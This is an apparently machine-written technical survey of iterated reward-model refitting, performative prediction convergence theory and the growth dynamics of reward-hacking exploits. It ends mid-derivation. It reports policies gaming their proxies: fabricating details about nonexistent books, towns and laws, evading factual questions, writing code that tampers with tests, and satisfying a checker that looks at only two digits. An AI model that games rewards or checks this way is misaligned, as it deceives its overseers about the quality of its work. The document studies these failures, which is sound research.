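# Refit frequency and the speed of exploit onset in repeated proxy correction

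## Refitting a proxy while it is being optimized

A proxy is a measurable score that people optimize in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. For example, a test suite stands in for working software, and a click count for a useful website. In machine learning, a common proxy is the reward model, a neural network that imitates human judgments to score another network's outputs. A proxy becomes a problem when the system being optimized finds outputs that score well but aren't useful to anyone. One remedy is refitting, in which people judge a fresh sample of the system's current outputs, re-estimate the proxy from those judgments, and continue training. Whether this works depends partly on how quickly bad behavior spreads compared with the time between corrections. If it spreads quickly, the system may have already changed by the time the proxy is corrected.

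### Why a higher score can mean a worse result

In a boat-racing game, developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses this case to illustrate how optimizing a proxy can break its correlation with the intended outcome, especially as the optimization grows more powerful.

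*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of behaviors, the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. For example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2. The paper proves that if behavior may include any mixture of random choices, a proxy is unhackable only when it is constant or orders all behavior exactly as the true objective does. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable. The definition does not address whether training will reach the bad behavior.

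*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how optimizing a fixed proxy can eventually reduce true value. In its example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, all of which draw on a limited pool of user attention, but the proxy counts only the first two. Optimizing the proxy helps at first. Later, revenue and engagement quality can rise only by taking attention from diversity and community well-being, and total value levels off and falls. If returns diminish in this way, and some uncounted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough makes true value arbitrarily low.

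### The running example: human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for making language models follow instructions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts. The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy. In each training step, the policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

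Most developers add a penalty for straying from the starting policy. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the policy receives

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where R is the reward model's score, π the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The penalty slows all movement, good and bad alike.

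An exploit is a kind of output that the proxy scores highly and the true objective does not. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented particulars about nonexistent books, towns and laws in 97% to 100% of probes, though they had already done so in 83% and 95% before training. The other rewarded the appearance of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how the user could look the answer up.

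These percentages are exploit shares, where the exploit share *q* is the fraction of outputs that use the exploit. A growing share does not necessarily lower true quality. In one of these runs, the proxy score rose for 600 steps, while true quality, measured by two larger reward models, peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

### The refit loop

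A reward model goes stale because it learned from the answers of an earlier policy. As the policy improves, it writes answers unlike any the reward model saw in training, and the scores become least reliable at the high end, which is where optimization is heading. The refit loop answers this in four steps:

1. Optimize the policy against the current proxy.
2. Sample outputs from the new policy.
3. Label those outputs according to the true objective.
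4. Refit the proxy on the labels, and return to step 1.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the loop as an algorithm. In its experiments, each round uses a larger reward model in place of a human judge to label answers to 1,000 prompts, then runs 6,000 training steps before the next refit.

Step 3 takes the most resources, and nothing in the training run can replace it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for automatic checkers, such as test suites, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A checker gives the same rewards whether all the answers it passes are correct or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record in both cases. A monitor that reads only that record cannot distinguish the two cases. Detecting an exploit therefore requires an audit, which checks an output against the true objective without using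 the proxy.

Developers have run the loop at very different speeds. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, describes weekly batches of human preference labels and five successive versions of the policy. It warns that reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly without exposure to the new policy's answers. A run of step-by-step reinforcement learning on the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. That is well under a week, so collecting labels probably limited the speed of the loop more than computation did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new human preferences.

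At the other extreme, *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs the proxy at every training step. Its proxy is a rubric, a written checklist for each prompt. A judge model compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from a stronger model, and if the high score looks unearned, it rewrites the faulty item or adds a prohibition. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar system, DR Tulu, that keeps adding negative rules as the policy finds loopholes. Because humans can't label at every step, the quality of the correction is limited by the quality of the judge model.

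### Two clocks

The refit interval and the transition width are informative mainly when considered together. The refit interval, *T*, is the number of training steps between refits. The transition width is the number of training steps the exploit share takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

In an invented example, an exploit's odds (exploit outputs divided by all others) triple every 50 steps. When the exploit's share of outputs rises from 10% to 90%, its odds multiply by 81, which is four triplings, so the transition width is 200 steps. The share reaches one half at step 600. Two teams watch the same run, one refitting every 10 steps and the other every 400. For simplicity, the example assumes that the refits don't affect the exploit.

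| Training step | Exploit share | Team refitting every 10 steps | Team refitting every 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.2% | refits | refits |
| 500 | 10% | refits | |
| 600 | 50% | refits | |
| 700 | 90% | refits | |
| 800 | 98.8% | refits | refits |

The team that refits frequently sees a gradual rise in exploit use, because it refits twenty times during the transition and the exploit's share never changes by more than about 5.5 percentage points between consecutive refits. The team that refits infrequently sees one policy that almost never uses the exploit, followed by one that almost always does.

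The two teams differ in their per-interval shift, the distance the output distribution moves between refits. Counting only the change in exploit share, the KL divergence from one refit to the next is at most 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the frequent team and 4.3 nats for the other. For comparison, picking the best of 256 sampled answers moves a policy by at most about 4.5 nats, according to the rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues. Proofs that repeated refitting converges require that small changes in the proxy produce small per-interval shifts.

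Exploits vary considerably in when they start and how fast they grow. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge model and found exploit onsets ranging from step 68 to step 478. Onset generally means the first step at which the exploit share passes a chosen threshold, but they required two smoothed measures to pass together: the gap between biased and clean scores, and the exploit's share of high-scoring outputs. In five of six runs, use of the exploit then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The remaining exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs. Steps differ in size between setups, so comparisons are rough, but most of these rises could start and finish within a single refit interval of thousands of steps.

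### What "sudden" can mean

Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking can occur suddenly, citing experiments in which true reward rises with the proxy and then collapses. "Suddenly" can describe at least three different situations, which need different remedies.

In one case, the exploit's share rises quickly but continuously within a single training run, so sampling often enough will find any intermediate share. The invented exploit above behaves this way. Here, a shorter refit interval reduces the shift per interval but requires more labeling.

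A true discontinuity can occur in how behavior responds to the proxy. For example, the cleaning robot might have enough battery to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for each of the small rooms and *w* for the kitchen. A robot that maximizes its total reward cleans the small rooms when *w* is below 2 and the kitchen when *w* is above 2. A refit that raises *w* from 1.99 to 2.01 switches the robot from the small rooms to the kitchen, and so would a smaller increase that crosses 2. The function from the proxy to the outputs it induces is called the distribution map, and this one has a jump at *w* = 2. The jump can be an improvement if the owner values the kitchen most, but limiting the size of the correction does not limit the size of the response. Refitting more often does not help a robot that fully re-optimizes after every refit. A language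 model that learns in small steps may still pass through the intermediate behavior on its way to the new optimum, in which case an observer would see only a fast, continuous rise.

People also use the word for a difference between two models with nothing observed in between. Suppose one model uses an exploit in 2% of its outputs and its larger successor does so in 60%. A gradual increase fits those two points as well as a sudden one does, and nobody may ever have trained a model of intermediate size. The team that must refit the proxy still faces a large shift, because its last labels came from the earlier model. But the gap is not evidence that the exploit spread quickly during any training run.

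### The dispute

People who favor continual correction hold that a proxy needs to be accurate only near the current policy, and that refitting can move the accurate region along as the policy moves. The clearest statement of this view is a guarantee by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the human replaces the proxy at regular intervals of length *T*, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. Around that state there is a region in which a higher proxy score implies higher true value. An optimizer with maximum speed *v* travels at most *vT* before the next correction. Every interval brings an improvement as long as that distance stays inside the region, so an optimizer twice as fast needs corrections twice as often.

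The practical evidence on this side is encouraging but limited. *Llama 2* reports checking its reward model against a more general one and seeing no divergence from human preferences. It hypothesizes that iterative updates may have helped prevent divergence, but reports no comparison run without them.

Sceptics reply that a capable optimizer may break the speed limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also assumes that the optimizer lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one it includes. Without that assumption, the optimizer could destroy an arbitrary amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in score, and the human's best worst-case strategy is to switch it off at once. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) raise a separate objection in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They argue that when a policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, the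 data it produces for the next refit can reinforce the reward model's errors. Their analysis assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, so this failure can occur even when refitting keeps pace. It is therefore a reason to doubt repeated refitting, whatever the optimizer's speed.

Wolf and colleagues leave open whether refitting would resolve the problem, merely postpone it, or set off a cycle of new exploits. In their own experiments, overoptimization shrank over the rounds but did not disappear. A long period before any exploit appears is weak evidence that repeated correction works. Stronger evidence would show that the per-interval shift stays small while an exploit is emerging, at an interval that is practical to label, and that repairing one exploit does not simply lead the policy to another.

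The sceptics must show an exploit that goes from rare to common within the refit interval developers actually use, in a setting where shortening the interval is either useless or too expensive. A steep curve on a plot is not enough, since any curve looks steep on a long enough axis. They must also show that the damage lasts. If the next refit removes the exploit, correcting it late means one bad interval, which may be tolerable in a training run but much less so in a deployed system.

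## When repeated refitting converges, and what a jump does to it

The refit loop is one of many problems in which using a model changes the data its next version learns from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit the bank's model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave these problems a common mathematical form and worked out when repeated retraining converges.

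### How the data respond to the model

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, a measure of its error on a data point z. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ), where D is the distribution map. Each round of retraining finds the parameters that do best on the data the previous model induced:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

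A stable point is a model with G(θ) = θ, so retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It need not be the best model to deploy, called the performative optimum, which has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check. One round of retraining is enough, whereas confirming an optimum requires knowing how the data would respond to every possible model.

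To measure how far the data move, Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. If all the data sit at 3 and move to 5, the distance is 2. If only a tenth of them move, it is 0.2. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

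W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

Two more constants describe the loss. It is strongly convex with constant γ if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It is smooth with constant β if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of movement in the parameters or in the data. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.)

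### The contraction argument

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable point. The proof compares retraining from two different starting models, θ and θ′.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two models induce data that are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. By smoothness, moving the data that far changes the average gradient of the loss by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
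3. G(θ′) minimizes the average loss on D(θ′), so the average gradient there is zero. On the other model's data, D(θ), the gradient at the same point is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
4. By strong convexity, the gradient at a distance r from a minimum is at least γr. The minimum on D(θ) is G(θ), so γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖.

Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

(If the parameters have hard limits, a minimum on the boundary may have a nonzero gradient, but a similar argument gives the same bound.) When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The factor affects how much labeling is needed, because every refit of a proxy needs new labels.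 At 0.5, seven rounds cut the distance more than a hundredfold, while at 0.99 the same reduction can take 459 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the bound with the squared loss (y − θ)², where every outcome y equals 1 + εθ. Here γ and β are equal, so the theorem requires ε < 1. The best prediction is the outcome itself, so each round replaces θ with 1 + εθ.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
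|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 5 | 13.1875 |

With ε = 0.5, the model approaches the stable point at 2, and its distance from that point halves every round. With ε = 1, there is no stable point. With ε = 1.5, there is a stable point at −2, but retraining moves the model away from it, and the distance grows by half every round.

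The other assumptions are also necessary. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it isn't strongly convex. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the lowest loss is at θ = −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the next refit moves θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is. A small change in the data is enough to move θ across its whole range. Sensitivity only limits how much the data change when θ changes, so strong convexity is needed to limit how much θ changes in response.

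The bound covers the worst case, and many problems are easier, so an ε above it is a warning but doesn't prove that retraining will fail. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, the bank took a single gradient step per round. The process converged at low sensitivities, even though every sensitivity they tried was above the theorem's cutoff for that method. However, the basic theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, their guarantee for full retraining requires ε to be below half the bound and brings the model only near the stable point. The number of samples required also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

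### Proxy as learner, policy as population

In proxy correction, the proxy is the learner and the policy is the population that responds to it. D(θ) is the distribution of labeled outputs that people collect after training the policy against proxy θ. The loss is the proxy's error in predicting those labels, and G is a refit. A stable point is a proxy that needs no correction when people check it on outputs from the policy trained against it.

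Repeated refitting converges when the corrections shrink toward zero. In that case, a small correction to the proxy changes the policy and its outputs, and refitting on the new outputs changes the proxy again, but by less than the first correction did. If a tiny correction makes the policy switch to an exploit, the second correction can be much larger than the first.

The theory matches practice only loosely, in two ways. First, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the distribution map treats the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. A policy usually continues training from where the last round left it, so its outputs also depend on earlier proxies. The map describes the policy's behavior well only if the policy trains long enough between refits to reach the same behavior from any starting point. A policy that takes a few small steps before the next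 refit responds only partially, and may shift much less than ε suggests.

Second, reward models are neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

### What replaces convexity for neural networks

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume that the loss is convex in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in a network's output even though it isn't convex in the weights. They also assume that the data respond to the model's predictions rather than to its parameters. This suits reward models, since policy training uses their scores and not their weights.

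In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))² / p(z) dz,

where p and p′ are the densities of the data that f and f′ induce. It must be at most ε times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. They also assume a maximum M for the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions, and a constant C that limits how rare a deployed model can make inputs that used to be common. Retraining then converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1.

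Dividing by p(z) makes this condition hard to meet when an exploit starts out rare. If the exploit share goes from q to q′ and nothing else changes, the divergence is (q′ − q)² / [q(1 − q)]. For the invented exploit whose odds triple every 50 steps, the divergence between refits is at most 0.012 for the team that refits every 10 steps, and 79 for the team whose 400-step interval contains the whole transition. A rise from one output in 10,000 to one in two gives about 2,500, and a rise from exactly zero gives infinity. The earth mover's distance for a rise from zero to one half would be modest, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that their theorem fails with that distance. They construct a problem in which retraining alternates between two models forever, for any value of ε.

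The full result also requires that the model can express the average of any two functions it can express, and a neural network of fixed size generally doesn't meet this condition. For such networks, the proof covers squared error, requires √(Cε)·M/γ to be below one half, and guarantees only that retraining reaches a neighborhood of the stable point. The neighborhood is smaller if the network can approximate the ideal predictor more closely. In a credit-scoring simulation with a small two-layer network, retraining converged at the settings where the theory predicted it would. This gives the approach some support, though loan applicants who change a few features are a much simpler case than a language model.

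### A jump leaves nothing to converge to

All of these conditions rule out a response that jumps. A simple example comes from Perdomo and colleagues, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses this version of it. The loss is squared error, (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1. The outcome z is 1 if θ is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

If θ starts at 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining sets θ to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining sets θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable point exists, because a stable θ would have to equal the outcome it induces, which is always 0 or 1, but 0 induces 1 and 1 induces 0. No finite ε describes this map either. Models at 0.5 and 0.5001 induce data a full unit apart, which is 10,000 times the distance between the models, and this ratio grows without limit as the two models get closer together.

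An invented case shows how a proxy could enter this cycle. Suppose a reward model gives an answer θ points for containing detail, whether the detail is useful or padding. A separate length penalty subtracts half a point for padding. If θ is at most 1/2, padding doesn't raise the score, and the detail in the policy's answers is all useful, with a true worth of 1. If θ is above 1/2, the policy pads every answer until almost all of the detail is worthless. Each refit sets θ to the average worth of the detail in the latest answers. When θ is high, the policy pads its answers, so the refit lowers θ to nearly 0. The padding then disappears, and the next refit raises θ back to 1.

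This cycle depends on the proxy being too coarse to separate useful detail from padding. People judge a given answer the same way whichever policy wrote it, so a reward model that scored the two separately could settle at 1 for useful detail and 0 for padding. More generally, a proxy that matched the true objective exactly would be stable whatever the policy did. Practical proxies don't match it exactly, so the theory can't rule out such cycles.

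Jumps also occur outside machine learning, wherever people act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help.

### When the jump is only a steep slope

A KL penalty turns the jump into a slope. Suppose that the policy starts with even odds of padding, and that training runs until the policy is optimal under a penalty of strength λ. Its odds of padding are then e^((θ − 1/2)/λ), and a refit sets θ to

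1 / (1 + e^((θ − 1/2)/λ)).

This function is continuous and has a stable point at 1/2. Its slope is steepest there, with magnitude 1/(4λ), so the theorem guarantees convergence if λ is above 1/4. With λ = 0.5, refitting from 0 gives 0.73, 0.39, 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, which approach 1/2. With λ = 0.1, refitting from 0.51, almost at the stable point, gives 0.475, 0.562, 0.349, 0.818, 0.040 and 0.990, and then keeps alternating between values near 0 and near 1. A steep enough slope therefore prevents convergence much as a jump does.

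The difference is that a stable point now exists. With one parameter, a developer could find it by trying values in between. With many parameters, this may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is slightly above 1. The contraction theorem covers ρ below 1. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find, and PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete, and researchers consider it unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

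The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift as an affine function of the parameters, which is the many-parameter version of the 1 + εθ example. Linear algebra would solve such a problem if the parameters were unbounded, but the proof restricts each one to between 0 and 1. The boundary is also sharp, though how far ρ must exceed 1 for the problem to be hard depends on how precise the answer has to be. With a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is hard at a ρ of about 1.07. Efficient algorithms exist for values of ρ even closer to 1, including some just above it, where plain retraining has no guarantee.

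Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity. For some problems with ρ slightly above 1, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters for any method that learns about the problem only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining returns. A better refit schedule therefore can't guarantee fast convergence in general. Both results concern the worst case, and nobody has shown that real reward models and policies produce problems this hard.

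### Pooling old data

So far, each refit has used only the latest data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, also studied refits on a weighted combination of the latest and earlier data. They first proved that the factor εβ/γ is tight for retraining on the latest data, meaning that on some problems retraining converges no faster. In a modified version of Mofakhami and colleagues' framework, they then showed that averaging the last two rounds slightly extends guaranteed convergence, from a ratio of 1 to about 1.155. They also proved that, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems on which no combination of past data can bring the factor below half of εβ/γ.

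In their credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss from each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Adding more rounds helped further, with diminishing returns. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether pooling preference data helps real reward models.

Farina and Perdomo get a much broader guarantee by weakening the goal to a stable mixture of models. A mixture chooses at random among several models, and it is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture induces.

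Farina and Perdomo use a method from online learning. In each round, an algorithm chooses θₜ and then incurs a loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero, even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing θₜ. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a deterministic no-regret algorithm receives one data point from D(θₜ) in each round, a uniform random choice among θ₁, …, θ_T is stable up to an error of Regret/T, in expectation. The loss must be bounded, but the result holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

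The proof works for any competing model θ*. The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average, over all rounds, of the expected value of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*) on data from D(θₜ). Replacing each expected value with the difference on the one data point the algorithm received introduces an error that averages zero given everything that came before, because the algorithm had fixed θₜ before that point arrived. These errors form a martingale difference sequence. What remains is the algorithm's actual loss minus the competitor's, which is at most the algorithm's regret. The proof never compares the data from two nearby models, so it doesn't require nearby models to induce similar data.

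Refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the threshold example, each refit sets θ to the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, this gives

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

which approaches 1/2. After t rounds the newest outcome has a weight of only 1/t, so pooling works like a damped update with ever smaller steps. The regret per round is about 0.24 after eight rounds and 0.025 after a hundred. Refitting on the latest data alone has a loss of 1 in every round, while a constant θ of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4, so its regret per round stays at 3/4.

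Farina and Perdomo also extend the theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which answers the objection about memory. The problem with neural networks remains in a different form. The theorem doesn't require convexity, but the algorithms they use to apply it have regret guarantees for convex losses, and training a large reward model has no such guarantee.

### What a stable mixture does not fix

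The theorem doesn't produce a single stable model, and in the threshold example none exists. Using the mixture in a refit loop would mean saving every proxy with the policy trained against it, then choosing one pair at random for each use. The theorem doesn't cover training one policy on the average of the proxies' scores, because that policy would respond to the average rather than to any one proxy.

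Behavior can also remain unstable when the mixture is stable. In the threshold example with pooled data, θ approaches 1/2, but the outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0. The value of θ alternates between exactly 1/2 and slightly more than 1/2, so in the padding story the policy switches between no padding and all padding at each refit. The changes to the proxy shrink toward zero while the per-interval shift stays as large as possible, so someone who watched only the proxy's parameters would wrongly conclude that the loop had converged.

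Stability also does not imply low loss. For a strongly convex loss, Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. The two are therefore close when ε is small, but a jump makes ε infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst-case examples in which the stable point has the highest possible loss on the data it induces.

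Even a low loss would show only that the proxy predicts labels accurately on the policy's current outputs, which may be poor. Suppose a policy writes answers worth 0.3, and the proxy correctly scores them at 0.3 but wrongly scores a better kind of answer, worth 0.9, at 0.1. If the policy never writes the better kind, refitting has no evidence of the mistake, and the proxy is stable and accurate on the answers the policy does write. In the padding story, a less accurate proxy leads to better behavior. Freezing θ at 0.4 gives a squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that pooled refitting approaches, but the policy trained against the frozen proxy never pads, whereas half of the policies in the pooled mixture do.

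## How fast an exploit spreads within a training run

The convergence conditions limit how far the policy's outputs may move between refits, but how far an exploit will move them depends on how quickly its share grows while the proxy stays fixed. Theory gives the shape of this growth and a formula for the largest change in any interval, and training runs give rough values for its speed.

### The growth equation

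Moya and colleagues derived an equation for this growth when the proxy is an automatic checker that passes or fails each output. They assume that the checker passes every correct output and some incorrect ones, which are the exploits. In this equation, *q* is the exploit share among passed outputs only. If the checker passes a fraction *p* of outputs, exploits make up *pq* of all outputs.

The derivation uses the gradient of each group's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the group's probability fastest. These gradients are *c* for correct outputs, *h* for exploits and *r* for rejected outputs.

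1. The log-odds of an exploit among passed outputs, log[q/(1 − q)], equal the log-probability of exploits minus the log-probability of correct outputs. Their gradient is therefore h − c.
2. All passed outputs earn the same reward, so training moves the parameters along the gradient of *p*. Because the probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, this gradient equals p(1 − p)[c + q(h − c) − r].
3. The log-odds change at a rate equal to the inner product of these two gradients, and *q* changes at q(1 − q) times that rate.

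The result is

dq/dt = p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) · [(h − c)·(c − r) + q‖h − c‖²].

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the square brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the parameter changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct outputs. For example, a policy that gets better at writing code might improve even more at writing code that tampers with the tests. When leakage is negative, learning the task works against the exploit.

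The second term is hack bias, which is never negative. Exploits earn reward in proportion to how often the policy produces them, so the more common they are, the more strongly they shift the parameters toward producing more of them.

The factor p(1 − p) slows growth when the checker passes almost nothing or almost everything, because nearly all outputs then earn the same reward. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) reduces this slowdown. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For a single prompt and a large group, the division replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. If the checker passes 99% of answers, growth is then about ten times as fast as it would be without the division.

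Correct outputs can become more common even as *q* rises. If *p* rises from 40% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, correct outputs grow from 36% to 56% of the total. Moya and colleagues prove that correct outputs become rarer exactly when p · dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) · dp/dt.

### Why equal rewards can favor an exploit

The checker rewards exploits and correct outputs equally, so it isn't obvious why their ratio should change. In the replicator equation, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, each strategy's share grows by a percentage equal to its reward minus the average reward, so two strategies with equal rewards stay in the same ratio. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a drift of this general type from GRPO in the limit without reward noise.

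*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares the replicator equation with ordinary gradient training of a softmax policy, which converts a numerical score for each strategy into a probability. Under gradient training, probability still concentrates on the best-rewarded strategies, but the ratios among their probabilities can change, unlike under the replicator equation. The paper does not determine the final split among those strategies.

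The simplest case in Moya and colleagues' paper has one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The correct answer and the exploit both pass, and whichever is more common gains on the other. In the growth equation, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the exploit gains only when *q* is above one half.

More generally, when leakage is negative, the exploit share grows only if it exceeds a threshold equal to the size of the leakage divided by ‖h − c‖². Moya and colleagues tested this in contextual bandits, one-step decision problems small enough for exact calculation. Their main setup started with a leakage of −1 and a ‖h − c‖² of 4, so the threshold started at 25%.

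| Starting exploit share | Correct outputs during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | rose throughout |
| 30% | rose, then fell |
| 50% | fell throughout |

They also varied the rejected outputs while keeping the exploits, the correct outputs and a 30% starting share the same. Correct outputs declined after a brief rise when the leakage was +1, but rose throughout the plotted range when it was −3. So outputs that earn no reward can affect whether an exploit takes over.

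An exploit that starts rare has almost no hack bias, so under this equation its early growth depends mainly on leakage. Positive leakage makes it spread, zero leakage lets it grow only very slowly, and negative leakage makes it rarer unless the leakage is close to zero. Outside the equation's assumptions, an exploit can also grow because it earns more reward than the alternatives. If a problem is so hard that the policy almost never solves it, the exploit competes mainly with failures, which earn less, so its share of all outputs rises.

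Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with twelve according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right only in those two. Fine-tuning had already raised the exploit share to 56% of accepted answers, and after 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 sampled answers per round, it was 98%. The checker then passed 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. If the log-odds of the exploit share rose steadily, the transition width was about 25 rounds. Because the exploit was already in the majority, the experiment can't show how a rare exploit gets started.

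The equation assumes exact gradients and continuous time. In the bandits, step-by-step training stayed within about 0.01 of the continuous solution at the largest learning rate tested. The gradients *c*, *h* and *r* can also change as the policy learns, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

### Constant and accelerating growth

Holding *p* and the three gradients fixed gives two simple growth curves. Let *s* be p(1 − p) times leakage, and let *a* be p(1 − p) times ‖h − c‖². The equation becomes

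dq/dt = q(1 − q)(s + aq).

If leakage dominates, the *aq* term is negligible and

dq/dt = s · q(1 − q).

This is logistic growth, in which the log-odds rise by *s* at every step. From a starting share q₀, the exploit reaches one half after ln[(1 − q₀)/q₀]/*s* steps. The transition from a 10% share to a 90% share multiplies the odds by 81, so its width is ln(81)/*s* steps. With q₀ = 0.001 and *s* = 0.1 per step, the exploit reaches one half after about 69 steps, and the transition is about 44 steps wide.

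If leakage is zero, only hack bias remains, and

dq/dt = a · q²(1 − q).

The log-odds now rise by *aq* per step, so growth is extremely slow while the exploit is rare and accelerates as it spreads. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time to reach one half:

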